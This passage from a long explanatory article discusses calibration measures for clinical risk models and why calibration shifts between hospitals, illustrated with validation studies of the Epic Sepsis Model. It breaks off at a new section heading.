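A vendor doesn't know every customer's threshold, and one hospital may use several. Researchers in computer science have therefore looked for a single number that limits any user's loss, however that user weighs errors. They start from proper losses, which are penalties on predicted probabilities that are smallest on average when the prediction is the true probability. The loss a hospital incurs when it applies its own threshold to p is a proper loss, because no prediction leads to a better decision than the true probability.

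Every proper loss is a weighted mixture of losses that each have a single threshold. *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (Gibbs and Tibshirani, 2025) attributes this result to Savage (1971) and Ehm and colleagues (2016). A graph of the best available action's expected loss against the patient's risk shows why. With two actions, the graph consists of two straight lines that meet at the threshold t. If physicians can withhold treatment, test or treat, it has three lines and bends at each of the two thresholds that Pauker and Kassirer derived. Each bend corresponds to one single-threshold loss, and a sharper bend gives that loss more weight. A smooth curve is the limit of many small bends.

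The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the average of (p − Y)² over patients. It equals twice the average loss over all thresholds t from 0 to 1, weighted equally, with C_FP = t and C_FN = 1 − t. Half of those thresholds are above 50%, where a false alarm counts as worse than a missed case. Few hospitals would weigh sepsis errors that way, so a good Brier score may reflect performance at thresholds they would never use.

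*U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a model with a good Brier score leads to worse decisions than the base rate would. In clinical terms, half of 1,000 patients have a condition, and a model gives every patient a risk of either 0% or 100%. It is right for 80% of the patients with the condition and 80% of those without it. Its Brier score is 0.20, better than the 0.25 of a forecaster who gives everyone a 50% risk. But a hospital with a threshold of 10% considers a missed case as bad as nine false alarms. If it follows the model, it has 100 false alarms and 100 missed cases, which together are as bad as 1,000 false alarms. If it acts on everyone, it has only 500 false alarms and no missed cases. *U-Calibration* proves that, for any single bounded proper loss, a forecaster can match the base rate on that loss and still do much worse than the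 base rate on another.

The U-calibration error is the most that any user, under any bounded proper loss, would have gained by predicting the base rate for everyone instead of using the model. A hospital that uses the base rate acts on every patient or on none, whichever is better at its threshold, so a U-calibration error of zero means that the model is not clinically harmful at any threshold. The error is never more than four times the ordinary calibration error, and checking one threshold at a time gives it to within a factor of two.

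A model can have zero U-calibration error and still lead to bad decisions. In an example from Hu and Wu, half of the cases get a prediction of 25% and never have the event, and the other half get 75% and always have it. No user would do better by using the base rate instead, so the error is zero. But a hospital with a threshold of 20% would act on every patient, including the half with no risk.

Hu and Wu therefore compare the predictions with their own corrected version, in which every p becomes the event rate among the patients who received it. Their calibration decision loss (CDL) is the most that any user could gain from this correction, over all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1. It is zero only if the model is perfectly calibrated. For a single threshold, the gain is the average, over patients with p and q on opposite sides of t, of

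|q − t| / max(t, 1 − t).

This is the excess-cost formula, scaled so that the larger of the two costs is 1. The largest gain at any single threshold is at least half of the CDL, so allowing decisions with many possible actions can at most double that gain. The choice of scale can change which hospital has the larger loss. In the two cases above, the loss is 0.40 false alarms at Hospital A and 0.25 at Hospital B. Measured in missed cases, the losses are 0.021 at Hospital A and 0.063 at Hospital B, so Hospital B's is larger.

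CDL and ECE are related by

ECE² ≤ CDL ≤ 2 × ECE.

Two models with an ECE of 0.05 show why the range is so wide. Suppose the first model's predictions are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and each is five points too high. A hospital with a 50% threshold makes the wrong decision only for the 5% of patients with predictions between 50% and 55%, whose actual risk averages 2.5 points below the threshold. Its loss is 0.05 × 0.025 / 0.5 = 0.0025, which equals ECE². Suppose the second model predicts a risk just under 50% for every patient when the actual risk is 55%. The same hospital makes the wrong decision for every patient and loses 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.10, twice the ECE.

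The sepsis scores at Mass General Brigham also had an ECE of 0.05, so the bounds put their CDL between 0.0025 and 0.10. Only 2.9% of encounters there involved sepsis, so a hospital that never alerted would lose at most 0.029 per patient on the same scale. The upper bound is well above that, so it isn't useful to the hospital. For rare conditions, a hospital learns more from the excess loss at its own threshold than from a bound that covers every possible user.

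### Why the worst case is hard to estimate

Computing the CDL requires the actual risk q for every value of p, and no finite set of patients provides that. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a perfectly calibrated model whose predictions are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. Any two patients almost certainly have different predicted risks, so each value occurs once and its observed event rate is either 0 or 1. Replacing each prediction with that observed rate appears to remove all error. The true CDL is zero, but the measured CDL is at least 1/9 however many patients the sample contains. Grouping patients with similar predictions avoids this, but the result then depends on how they are grouped.

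Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025) show in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* that the loss from miscalibration is hard to estimate because the model is compared with every possible correction. They compare it only with corrections from a chosen family of post-processing functions, and the number of patients needed then depends on the family's VC dimension, d. This is the largest number of predicted risks that the family, combined with a threshold, can sort into "act" and "do not act" in every possible way. Estimating the loss to within ε takes roughly d / ε² patients. If the family contains all functions, d is infinite and no sample is large enough.

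Restricting corrections to monotone functions, which never reverse the order of two patients, makes the problem tractable. Applying a threshold to a monotone correction always produces a rule of the form "act if p is above some cutoff". Such a rule can classify a single prediction either way, but it cannot select the lower of two predictions and reject the higher, so d is 1. For a hospital with one threshold, a monotone correction is equivalent to moving the threshold. The hospital can therefore estimate how much it loses by using its own threshold instead of the best cutoff on the same score. Common recalibration methods, including isotonic regression, also choose from monotone functions.

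Rossellini and colleagues had already bounded this loss in 2025 with a simpler measure, the cutoff calibration error. For each range of predicted risks, an analyst takes the difference between the number of events and the sum of the predictions in that range, then divides by the total number of patients. The cutoff calibration error is the largest such difference, in either direction, over all ranges. The loss under monotone corrections is at most twice this error. The measure's sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so quadrupling the number of patients halves it.

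Gopalan and colleagues prove that restricting to smooth functions does not help. A function with a gentle slope can still cross a threshold any number of times by small amounts, and each crossing reverses a decision. The difficulty disappears if the losses also change gradually with p, but the loss for a fixed alert threshold changes abruptly.

Bairaktari and colleagues object that monotone corrections miss some errors. Suppose patients with a predicted risk of 12% have an actual risk of 30%, and those with a predicted risk of 22% have an actual risk of 15%. Hospital B should act on the first group and not the second, but no single cutoff on the score achieves that. In their experiments, the cutoff calibration error stopped tracking users' losses when the best correction was not monotone.

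Their alternative allows every correction but changes how people use the predictions. The user randomly rounds each predicted risk to one of the two nearest points on a grid, keeping the average the same, and then applies the threshold. Their measure, soft-binned CDL, has nearly the same sampling error as the cutoff calibration error, and the user's loss is at most four times its value. This rounding makes the risk scale coarser. If the soft-binned CDL were 0.05, the grid would have steps of about three percentage points. A patient with a predicted risk of 4% would then have about a 28% chance of being rounded up past Hospital A's threshold, so two identical patients could receive different care. Always rounding down removes the randomness, but Hospital A would then act only on predicted risks of about 6% or more.

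### Choosing a threshold when the risks may be wrong

A hospital that has just installed a model may have no outcomes of its own to check the predictions against. Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, consider a hospital that knows only a limit α on how far the predicted risks may be off. They look for the threshold with the smallest worst-case regret. Regret is the net benefit lost compared with the best other threshold, and the worst case covers every population and every model within the limit.

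Suppose no predicted risk is off by more than 8 percentage points, and a patient at Hospital A has a predicted risk of 4%. The actual risk could be anywhere from 0% to 12%. If the hospital acts and the risk is 0%, its loss is equivalent to 0.05 × 20 = 1 false alarm. If it does nothing and the risk is 12%, its loss is equivalent to 0.07 × 20 = 1.4 false alarms. It should therefore act, although 4% is below its usual threshold of 5%. The two possible losses are equal at a predicted risk of 2%, which becomes its new threshold.

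The general rule is to use a threshold of 2t − α when t is between α / 2 and α, and to act on everyone when t is smaller than α / 2. Between α and 1 − α, the threshold does not change, because the actual risk could be equally far above or below the prediction and the two possible losses balance. Hospital B would therefore keep its 20% threshold. Above 1 − α, the rule is reversed and raises the threshold.

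If α limits the average error instead of the largest, the rule is more cautious, because the whole error could fall on a few patients. For a threshold t below α, the new threshold is 1 + α − α / t, or 0 if that is negative. With an α of 8%, Hospital A would have to act on every patient.

Following that advice can greatly reduce net benefit. In the previous section's example, acting on everyone gave Hospital A a net benefit of −17.9 per 1,000 patients, compared with 20.0 for a calibrated model at its usual threshold. The rule does not account for the event rate, and it protects against poor results in populations that the hospital may never see.

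Rothblum and Yona tested the method on 2,159 patients with traumatic brain injury, 23% of whom died within six months. They trained a model without telling it which patients had hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen, before or at admission. The model was much less well calibrated for patients with hypoxia, and at some thresholds it was worse for them than using no model. Shifting the thresholds to allow for an average error of up to 0.2 effectively eliminated this harm. The method also helped when they trained the model on a small sample. With more training data, allowing for a large average error made decisions too cautious and lost net benefit.

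The version based on the largest error often reduced net benefit, even when the researchers set α to the error they had measured. High-risk groups had few patients and large errors, and these errors changed decisions at low thresholds, where the model was useful. The researchers also averaged most of their results over thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1, so the averages are a poor guide for a hospital with a threshold of 5%. The method works best when α is close to the real error, and a hospital needs local outcomes to estimate that error. If it had enough of them, it could correct the predicted risks instead.

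## Why calibration changes from one hospital to the next

Hospitals that use the same model can get very different calibration plots. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) groups the reasons into differences in the patients, in how a hospital treats and records them, and in how the event is defined. Each has a typical effect on the plot, but some of these effects look alike, so a hospital often can't identify the cause from the plot alone.

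### How much calibration varies

Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022), in *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, measured the variation using eICU, a database of US intensive care stays from 2014 and 2015. They used 70,126 stays at 179 hospitals, and the middle half of those hospitals had death rates between 3.9% and 9.3%. They took the ten hospitals with the most stays, trained a mortality model on 1,631 stays from each, and tested every model at the other nine. The median calibration slope was 0.85, and half of the slopes fell between 0.73 and 0.98, so the predicted risks were usually too extreme.

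Only part of this error came from changing hospitals. The slope fell by a median of only 0.07 between held-out patients at the training hospital and patients at other hospitals. At these death rates, 1,631 stays include roughly 100 deaths, which makes overfitting likely. When the researchers pooled hospitals into four US regions and trained on 5,000 stays from one region, the median slope in the others was 0.97. A vendor's model trained on hundreds of thousands of stays should therefore have a slope closer to 1 than these small models did.

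Calibration can vary between hospitals even after the model is recalibrated at each one. Smit, Krijthe and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of an early warning model for hospitalized COVID-19 patients*, used 3,514 admissions at six Dutch hospitals to predict whether a ward patient would go to intensive care or die unexpectedly within 24 hours. For each hospital, they refitted the model every month on the other five and recalibrated it on that hospital's own earlier patients. The calibration intercept was 0.03 across all six hospitals, which is close to ideal, but it ranged from −0.37 to 0.49 at individual hospitals, and the slope ranged from 0.55 to 1.11. If the slope were correct and only the intercept were off, a predicted risk of 10% would mean an actual risk of about 7% at the lowest intercept and 15% at the highest.

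Some of this spread is due to chance, since the six hospitals had only 541 events in total. *Perinatal risk assessment in pregnancies complicated by early‐onset fetal growth restriction* tested a model at one hospital after another and found consistent calibration slopes but very different intercepts. Most of that difference came from one hospital with few patients.

### When the event is more or less common

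Suppose a new hospital has more cases than the hospitals that supplied the training data, but patients with the event look the same at both, and so do patients without it. Let π be the prevalence in the training data and π′ the prevalence at the new hospital. Bayes' rule gives the odds of the event for a patient with record x:

odds = π / (1 − π) × Pr[x | Y = 1] / Pr[x | Y = 0].

The last fraction compares how common this record is among patients with and without the event. Under the assumption above, it is the same at both hospitals, so only the first factor changes:

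new odds = old odds × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)].

If the prevalence rises from 5% to 10%, the correction factor is (1/9) / (1/19), or about 2.11. A predicted risk of 0.20 means odds of 0.25. Multiplying by 2.11 gives odds of 0.53, which is a risk of 0.35.

The factor is the same for every patient, so all the log-odds rise by ln 2.11, or 0.75. The calibration intercept is therefore 0.75 and the slope stays at 1. On the calibration plot, the curve bows above the diagonal. A predicted risk of 1% corresponds to an actual risk of about 2%, 41% to 59%, and 90% to 95%. If Hospital B, whose threshold is 20%, used the uncorrected risks, it would act only on patients whose actual risk was 35% or more.

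A change in prevalence can make a model's predicted risks wrong without affecting how well it ranks patients. Van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, proves that sensitivity, specificity and AUROC stay the same when only the prevalence changes. In one of his simulations, a diagnostic model was trained where 20% of patients had the disease, then used at a hospital where 50% did. The AUROC did not change, but a patient with a predicted risk of 20% had an actual risk of 50%.

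The assumption is rarely exactly true. The formula would turn a 20% risk at Mass General Brigham's academic centres into 5% at its critical access hospitals, where sepsis is about a quarter as common, but this would be right only if sepsis looked the same at both. A small hospital that transfers its sickest patients would see milder cases. Van Amsterdam notes that systematic reviews find that a test's sensitivity and specificity vary with prevalence.

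### When the mix of patients changes

A hospital may also have more events because it admits more high-risk patients. If the model predicts the right risk for every type of patient, it stays calibrated. More patients fall towards the right of the plot, but the points stay on the diagonal. Van Amsterdam also proves this, provided that every type of patient at the new hospital occurred in the training data. The AUROC will usually change, because ranking patients is easier when their risks are far apart.

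The prevalence correction would make predictions less accurate if the event rate had doubled from 5% to 10% only because the hospital has more high-risk patients. A patient with a predicted risk of 20% would still have an actual risk of 20%, but the correction would raise the prediction to 35%. A hospital therefore can't choose the right adjustment from its event rate alone.

Van Amsterdam offers a rule of thumb for which measure should stay stable when the case mix changes. For prognosis models it should be calibration, because they mostly use causes of a future event, such as age and cholesterol for a heart attack. For diagnostic models it should be AUROC instead, because they mostly use effects of a present illness, such as chest pain. He tested part of this on 1,170 validation studies of 342 cardiovascular models. As expected, the change in AUROC from the original study to the validation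 study varied about eight times as much for prognosis models as for diagnostic ones. But only 16 of the studies concerned diagnostic models, and the data had no measure of calibration. A sepsis model fits neither category well, because age and chronic illness come before the infection while fever and a fast pulse result from it.

A change in case mix harms calibration when the model is wrong for some types of patient and its errors cancel out only in the original mix. If frail patients have a higher risk than the model predicts, for example, it will underestimate average risk at a hospital that sees more of them.

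Several of the cases Swaminathan and colleagues collected fit this pattern. CHARGE-AF, a model that predicts atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm), came from a community study and underestimated risk in stroke patients at an academic hospital. A model that predicts death after a heart attack, built on participants in a randomised trial, underestimated risk in the community, where patients were older and more often had other illnesses. Those differences affected the model's calibration because it did not fully capture them.

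The calibration plot can also tilt instead of shifting. When tested on an older group, two dementia models developed on younger people gave risks that were too low at the bottom of the scale and too high at the top. Refitting the intercept did not correct this, because the links between dementia and predictors such as body mass index and cholesterol change with age.

A single group of patients can cause much of the difference in a model's performance between hospitals. *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction* tested models trained at single hospitals and found that excluding cardiac surgery patients brought performance at other hospitals closer to performance at the training hospital. The researchers still warned of poor calibration in patient subgroups.

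### When treatment, policy or behaviour differs

Two patients with identical records can have different risks because their hospitals will treat them differently. One model overestimated the risk of delirium, a state of acute confusion, when researchers tested it on intensive care patients in several countries. Swaminathan and colleagues report that this was probably because units had different admission policies and sedation protocols, and the depth and length of sedation affect delirium. Another model, which predicted the seven-year risk of chronic heart and metabolic disease, used data from 1989 to 2005. It overestimated risk in a study that ran from 2004 to 2012, when more people took statins and blood pressure drugs.

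These explanations are plausible, but the researchers proposed them after seeing the error, and a different explanation might have fitted just as well. Swaminathan and colleagues list diet as another possible reason why a cardiovascular model overestimated risk in a more recent group of patients.

The shape of the calibration plot depends on which patients get better care. If a treatment cuts everyone's risk by a third, the whole curve falls below the diagonal. If a hospital gives it only to patients with a risk above 20%, patients with a predicted risk of 30% have an actual risk of 20%, while a predicted risk of 10% stays correct. The curve then bends down at the top, which looks like overfitting. Staff who respond to the model's own alerts can produce the same bend.

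The effect is more direct when the event is itself a decision. In the Dutch study, nearly all the events were admissions to intensive care, for which there is no universal guideline. Smit and colleagues suggest that the model overestimated risk at one hospital, which had no medium or high care units, because its admission policy was relatively conservative. Length of stay also depends on local decisions. *A clinical-deep learning model for prolonged length of stay* tested a model for patients having a repair of the aorta. The model's calibration intercept was 0.005 at the original hospital and 1.633 at a second one, so the predicted odds at the second hospital were about five times too low. The researchers suggest that differences in discharge policies, care pathways or referrals explain the change.

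A treatment can also be one of the model's inputs. Butler and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that uses a prescription for donepezil, an Alzheimer's drug, to predict severe dementia within two years. The prescription is a sign of high risk at a clinic that prescribes the drug only for advanced symptoms, but the same model would overestimate risk at a clinic that prescribes it early.

### When the same entry means something different

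Family history of prostate cancer is the best-documented example of a risk factor that is recorded differently in different settings. PCPTRC, a model of prostate cancer risk, came from a screening trial in which staff had to record family history for everyone. Trial protocols tend to count any affected relative, even a distant one who had a harmless cancer in old age. In ordinary clinics, doctors tend to note a family history only when it is striking, such as an aggressive cancer in a young, close relative. A recorded family history therefore indicates a higher risk in a clinic than in a trial.

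Suppose that 50 of 1,000 men have a striking family history and a 40% risk of cancer, and 150 have a trivial one and the same 20% risk as everyone else. A trial records a family history for all 200, whose average risk is 25%, so a model trained on the trial predicts 25% for any man with a recorded family history. A clinic records it only for the 50, so the model predicts 25% for men whose risk is 40%. Its predictions for everyone else are correct. On the calibration plot, the points for these 50 men are far above the diagonal and the rest are on it, or the error is hidden because the men are grouped with many others who have the same predicted risk.

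This explanation has better support than most of the others. The best-fitting weight for family history differed between settings, and a second model built on clinical records was well calibrated in both the North American and European cohorts where PCPTRC was poorly calibrated.

Other inputs also vary in how they are measured or recorded. Butler and colleagues give the example of a model trained on body mass index measured in a clinic and then used with patients' own reports of their weight and height. They also point out that two clinicians can give the same patient different scores on the Glasgow Coma Scale, a bedside rating of consciousness. In *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, Pike (2026) left this scale out when moving a model between databases because hospitals recorded its components and coded unassessable responses differently. He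 also left out ventilation because he could not establish a matching definition of a ventilation episode.

### When measurements are missing or late

A test result is informative both for its value and because someone ordered the test. Suppose doctors at one hospital measure lactate, a blood marker of poor circulation, only in patients who look unwell. Among patients whose lactate would be normal, a fifth look unwell, and 8% of those die, compared with 2% of the rest. A model trained there learns to predict 8% for a patient with a normal result. A second hospital tests everyone. If its patients are the same, a normal result there means a risk of 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.2%, but the model still predicts 8%. Hospital A, with its 5% threshold, would act on all these patients.

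Pike tested how well such patterns transfer. He trained mortality models on the first 48 hours of data from 7,762 patients at the hospital behind MIMIC, a widely used intensive care database. Adding trends in vital signs and laboratory values raised the AUROC both for later patients at that hospital and for 43,878 patients at 204 eICU hospitals. Adding the timing and frequency of measurements as well raised the AUROC again at the original hospital, from 0.870 to 0.876, but lowered it slightly at the eICU hospitals, from 0.819 to 0.818. The model with timing and frequency did better at only 48% of the eICU hospitals.

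Measurement timing was still useful at those hospitals for a model trained there. When Pike trained on eICU, using the timing improved predictions at held-out hospitals and on MIMIC. He suggests that a model can use timing at new hospitals only if its training data include varied measurement practices, which would favour vendors that pool data from many hospitals.

Removing the last 12 hours of measurements hurt every version of the model more than removing the same number of measurements at random. The drop in performance was more than four times as large for the version that used timing as for the one that used only trends. Retraining on similarly sparse records restored the advantage of using timing.

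*Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) separates changes between hospitals in the share of patients without a measurement from changes in the model's errors among those patients. The paper tests a correction for these changes on 106,488 records from 82 eICU hospitals. The method outputs a set of possible outcomes (death, survival, both or neither) rather than a risk, and the set should contain the true outcome for 90% of patients. It uses one cutoff for patients who had the measurement whose availability varied most between hospitals, and another for patients who did not.

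With a logistic regression, this cut the larger of the two groups' errors from 4.0 to 2.1 percentage points when the researchers pooled patients from all the test hospitals. Within individual hospitals, the average improvement was only about 0.5 points, mostly because pooling had let errors in opposite directions cancel out, as they can on a pooled calibration plot. With a set of decision trees, the pooled error fell slightly and the average error within hospitals rose slightly, though both changes were small enough to be due to chance. These two results differed because pooling gives more weight, for each group of patients, to the hospitals where that group is common.

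### When hospitals count the event differently

PCPTRC also underestimated risk because doctors had moved from taking six tissue samples in a biopsy to taking 12, which finds more cancers, and pathologists had begun to grade more cancers as high-grade. The recorded event rate could therefore rise even if the disease itself had not changed. Similarly, doctors had no diagnosis code for COVID-19 until April 2020, so hospitals recorded earlier cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress syndrome. Definitions of sepsis also vary, and this has large effects on Epic's model.

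If a hospital's records miss a fixed share of events at random, even a perfectly calibrated model will have a calibration curve that is a straight line below the diagonal. When the records miss 40% of events, for example, patients with a predicted risk of 50% appear to have a risk of 30%.

### Telling the causes apart

Suppose a model was calibrated at hospitals where 5% of patients had the event, and a new hospital's records show 3%. The event may really be rarer there, with patients otherwise looking the same, which would multiply the odds by about 0.6. Or 5% of patients may still have the event, but the records miss 40% of cases.

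| Predicted risk | Recorded rate if the event is rarer | Recorded rate if records miss 40% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.1% | 3.0% |
| 20% | 13.0% | 12.0% |
| 50% | 37.5% | 30.0% |
| 90% | 84.4% | 54.0% |

The two curves are far apart only at high predicted risks, where hospitals have few patients. In the Dutch study, the vast majority of predictions were below 20%, and the researchers found calibration above that level hard to judge. Telling 13% from 12% reliably would take about 8,000 patients with predictions near 20%. The AUROC does not help either, because it stays the same if the event is rarer and falls only from 0.80 to about 0.79 if records miss 40% of cases.

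The hospital should lower the predicted risks if the event is rarer there, but leave them alone if its records miss cases, because lowering them would then hide patients who need treatment. Staff could find out which is true by reading the charts of a sample of patients without the diagnosis code, but not by analyzing the coded data further.

Statistical methods can narrow the search for a cause when a hospital has data from both places. In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) split a model's loss of accuracy into two steps. The first swaps in the new hospital's patients but keeps the old hospital's risk for each type of patient. The second also swaps in the new hospital's risks. At each step, they look for a group of patients for whom the model's accuracy has fallen sharply, and then for a few variables that could explain the drop.

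They applied this to a readmission model that moved from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which serves many patients regardless of their ability to pay. Accuracy fell by 6.1% overall and by 15.4% in a group that made up 42% of the new hospital's patients. The number of emergency visits stood out at both steps, which suggested that the variable had changed meaning. The researchers checked how each hospital's data had been extracted and found that the two hospitals had counted these visits differently. After they corrected the count, the change in patients no longer caused a significant drop in accuracy in any group.

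The researchers used the analysis to decide where to look, but they had to inspect the extraction procedure to confirm the cause. The method also needs a lot of data. In a simulation with 8,000 patients from each hospital, it detected a changed risk in a subgroup only 56% of the time. It measured accuracy instead of calibration, so it could miss an error in the predicted risks that did not change the model's classifications.

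Other methods rely on an assumption that the hospital would need to test. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) separates the effect of prevalence from other causes by reweighting patients so that the compared groups have the same event rate. In a sample of eICU data, the effect of prevalence was large. But the reweighting assumes that within each group, patients with the event look the same at any prevalence, so it cannot test whether they do.

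Most validation studies list possible reasons for a change in calibration without determining which ones are responsible. *Explainable Multimodal Machine Learning Predicts 90-Day Treatment Failure in Older Patients* found that the calibration of a pelvic fracture model varied across five hospitals. The researchers suggest case mix, admission pathways, surgical practice, rehabilitation capacity and follow-up as reasons, without separating their effects. Successful recalibration does not identify the cause either. In *External validation of machine learning models for estimation of mortality*, fewer hip fracture patients died than in the original data, and recalibrated predictions matched the outcomes well. Recalibration would have produced that match whether the patients were healthier in ways the model did not capture or the hospitals were better at keeping them alive.

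Researchers have also tried, with poor results, to build models that withstand differences between hospitals without anyone having to identify them. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) cites a study in which several leading methods failed to improve mortality prediction across eICU hospitals, and another that found the same across years in MIMIC. Butler and colleagues give a reason to expect this, which is that each method assumes a particular kind of change. In their fictional example, investigators reweight a sepsis model's data to match a new hospital's patients, but performance barely improves because the real difference is in the monitoring equipment.

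## The Epic Sepsis Model in different hospitals

Researchers outside Epic have tested both versions of its sepsis model at many hospitals, and their results show how much its performance varies between sites. Dutta and colleagues call it perhaps the most widely implemented machine learning model in health care. By Epic's count, 125 health care organisations were running version 1 in May 2025 and 78 were running version 2. By August, 95 organisations, which own the 731 hospitals mentioned earlier, were using version 2, and more than 100 still used version 1. Most published results measure how well the model ranks patients. The evidence on its calibration is thinner and often indirect.

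### The first version

Epic released version 1 of its sepsis model in 2018. It is a penalised logistic regression, which takes a weighted sum of a patient's data, with the weights shrunk during fitting to limit overfitting. Epic fitted the weights on pooled records from three health care organisations, and every hospital used the same weights. The score runs from 0 to 100, but Epic suggested alerting at a score between 5 and 8 (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*).

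Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model. In 2021 Andrew Wong and other researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 stays at their own hospital and found 0.63. At the hospital's threshold of 6, the model alerted on nearly one patient in five but missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the gap in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. In Singh's view, the model had learned to predict which sepsis cases clinicians would recognise and when.

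Kamran and colleagues measured how much the timing of the scores mattered, using 77,582 stays at the same hospital. The AUROC was 0.87 when they included every score up to discharge. It fell to 0.62 when they kept only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when they kept only scores from before the first sign of treatment. The model had less data at that earlier point, but a warning would have been most useful then.

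A 2023 research letter by Patrick Lyons and colleagues compared the model's performance at nine hospitals in one network, with more than 800,000 encounters. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, version 1 did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to tell apart from other problems in sicker patients. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) lists the nine results. The link with sepsis rates depends heavily on two hospitals, which had rates of about 12% and AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.56. Among the other seven, the hospital with the highest rate, 8.2%, had an AUROC of 0.70, while one with a rate of 6.5% had an AUROC of 0.60.

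### Version 2 at four health systems

Version 2 replaced the regression with decision trees, changed the definition of sepsis used in training and let each customer retrain the model on its own records. Wong and colleagues tested it in 2026 on 227,091 encounters at the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University, Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and MetroHealth, a safety-net hospital in Cleveland. All four had retrained the model before switching it on. To compare the sites, the researchers found the score threshold at which the model detected 60% of sepsis cases at each one. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the published figures.

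| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Sepsis rate | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Sepsis rate after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| False alarms per true alarm | 6.7 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
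| Alerts per 1,000 encounters | about 190 | about 150 | about 80 | about 50 |

Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria within their first hour and had no complete blood count yet, because the model's scores are unstable in that situation and Epic advises hospitals to ignore them. These patients made up 30.1% of all sepsis cases at Michigan and 9.8% at Emory. Catching 60% of the remaining cases therefore means catching about 42% of all cases at Michigan and 54% at Emory, so the common target was not quite the same at each site.

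Version 2 outperformed version 1 at every site and every threshold. Version 1 had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients, so comparing version 2 with the 0.63 from 2021 overstates the improvement. Part of the variation between sites probably comes from the kinds of encounters they counted. At Mass General Brigham, 68% of encounters were emergency department visits that ended without admission, and only 0.3% of those involved sepsis. Dutta and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.89 over all encounters but 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. Emory and MetroHealth, where the AUROC was highest, had a median stay of only 0.2 days, which suggests that short emergency visits made up much of their data. Wong and colleagues also note that these two sites had more sepsis that began in the emergency department, which is easier to predict than sepsis that develops later.

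### One sensitivity target, four trade-offs

A vendor or a regulator might consider it fair to ask every hospital to catch 60% of sepsis cases. Meeting that target produces 6.7 false alarms for each true one at Michigan and 2.8 at Oregon. Hospital B from the earlier examples considers a missed case as bad as four false alarms. Its net benefit per 1,000 encounters would be about 11 with Oregon's alerts, 5 with Emory's, zero with MetroHealth's and −17 with Michigan's.

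As with Hospital A's alerts, these ratios are averages, and the ratio is worse for patients who only just reach the cut. At Mass General Brigham, a cut that catches 60% of cases produces about 88 alerts per 1,000 encounters, of which 18 are correct, or about four false alarms per true one. Lowering the cut to a score of 9 catches 82% of cases and produces about 212 alerts, of which 24 are correct, or about eight false alarms per true one. But the extra 124 alerts find fewer than seven more cases, so each of those cases comes with about 18 false alarms. If the hospital accepted at most ten false alarms per true one, the average would look acceptable, but the extra alerts would not be worth having.

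For the other four systems, Wong and colleagues plot performance at every cut but give exact figures for only one, so the false alarm rates below are rough estimates. If, on a suitably stretched scale, the scores of patients with and without sepsis form two bell curves of equal width, the AUROC fixes the distance between the curves. Specificities calculated this way are within about two percentage points of the published ones. On this assumption, patients just above the cut that gives 60% sensitivity would include about 14 false alarms per true case at Michigan, 7 at Oregon, 8 at Emory and 13 at MetroHealth. A shared sensitivity target would therefore make Michigan and MetroHealth act as if a missed case were up to twice as bad as it is at the other two, whatever their clinicians thought.

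### What a score of 35 means

If the score were a probability, each hospital could set its threshold according to how it weighs missed cases against false alarms. But Tuttle and colleagues note that the score is not an absolute probability, and the results from the four systems support this. If a score of 35 meant a 35% risk, at least 35% of the patients who reached 35 would have sepsis, because many of them would go on to score higher. At MetroHealth, only 20% did. At Emory, 25% of patients who reached 37 had sepsis, and at Michigan, 13% of those who reached 14 did. Read as percentages, the scores would overstate risk greatly at some sites and perhaps only slightly at others.

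Dutta and colleagues found that no more than half of alerts were correct at any score cutoff, including high cutoffs that few patients reached. Their decision curves showed a net benefit only at low threshold probabilities, which give false alarms little weight.

Thresholds don't carry over between versions of the model either. At Michigan, 12% of version 1's alerts were correct at a threshold of 6, and 13% of version 2's at a threshold of 14, though the two studies defined sepsis differently.

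Wong and colleagues drew a calibration plot for each site, but they put the plots in a supplement, and the article has no calibration intercept or slope. A hospital can learn from the article how well the model ranked patients at four other sites, but not what risk went with a given score.

### Three definitions of sepsis

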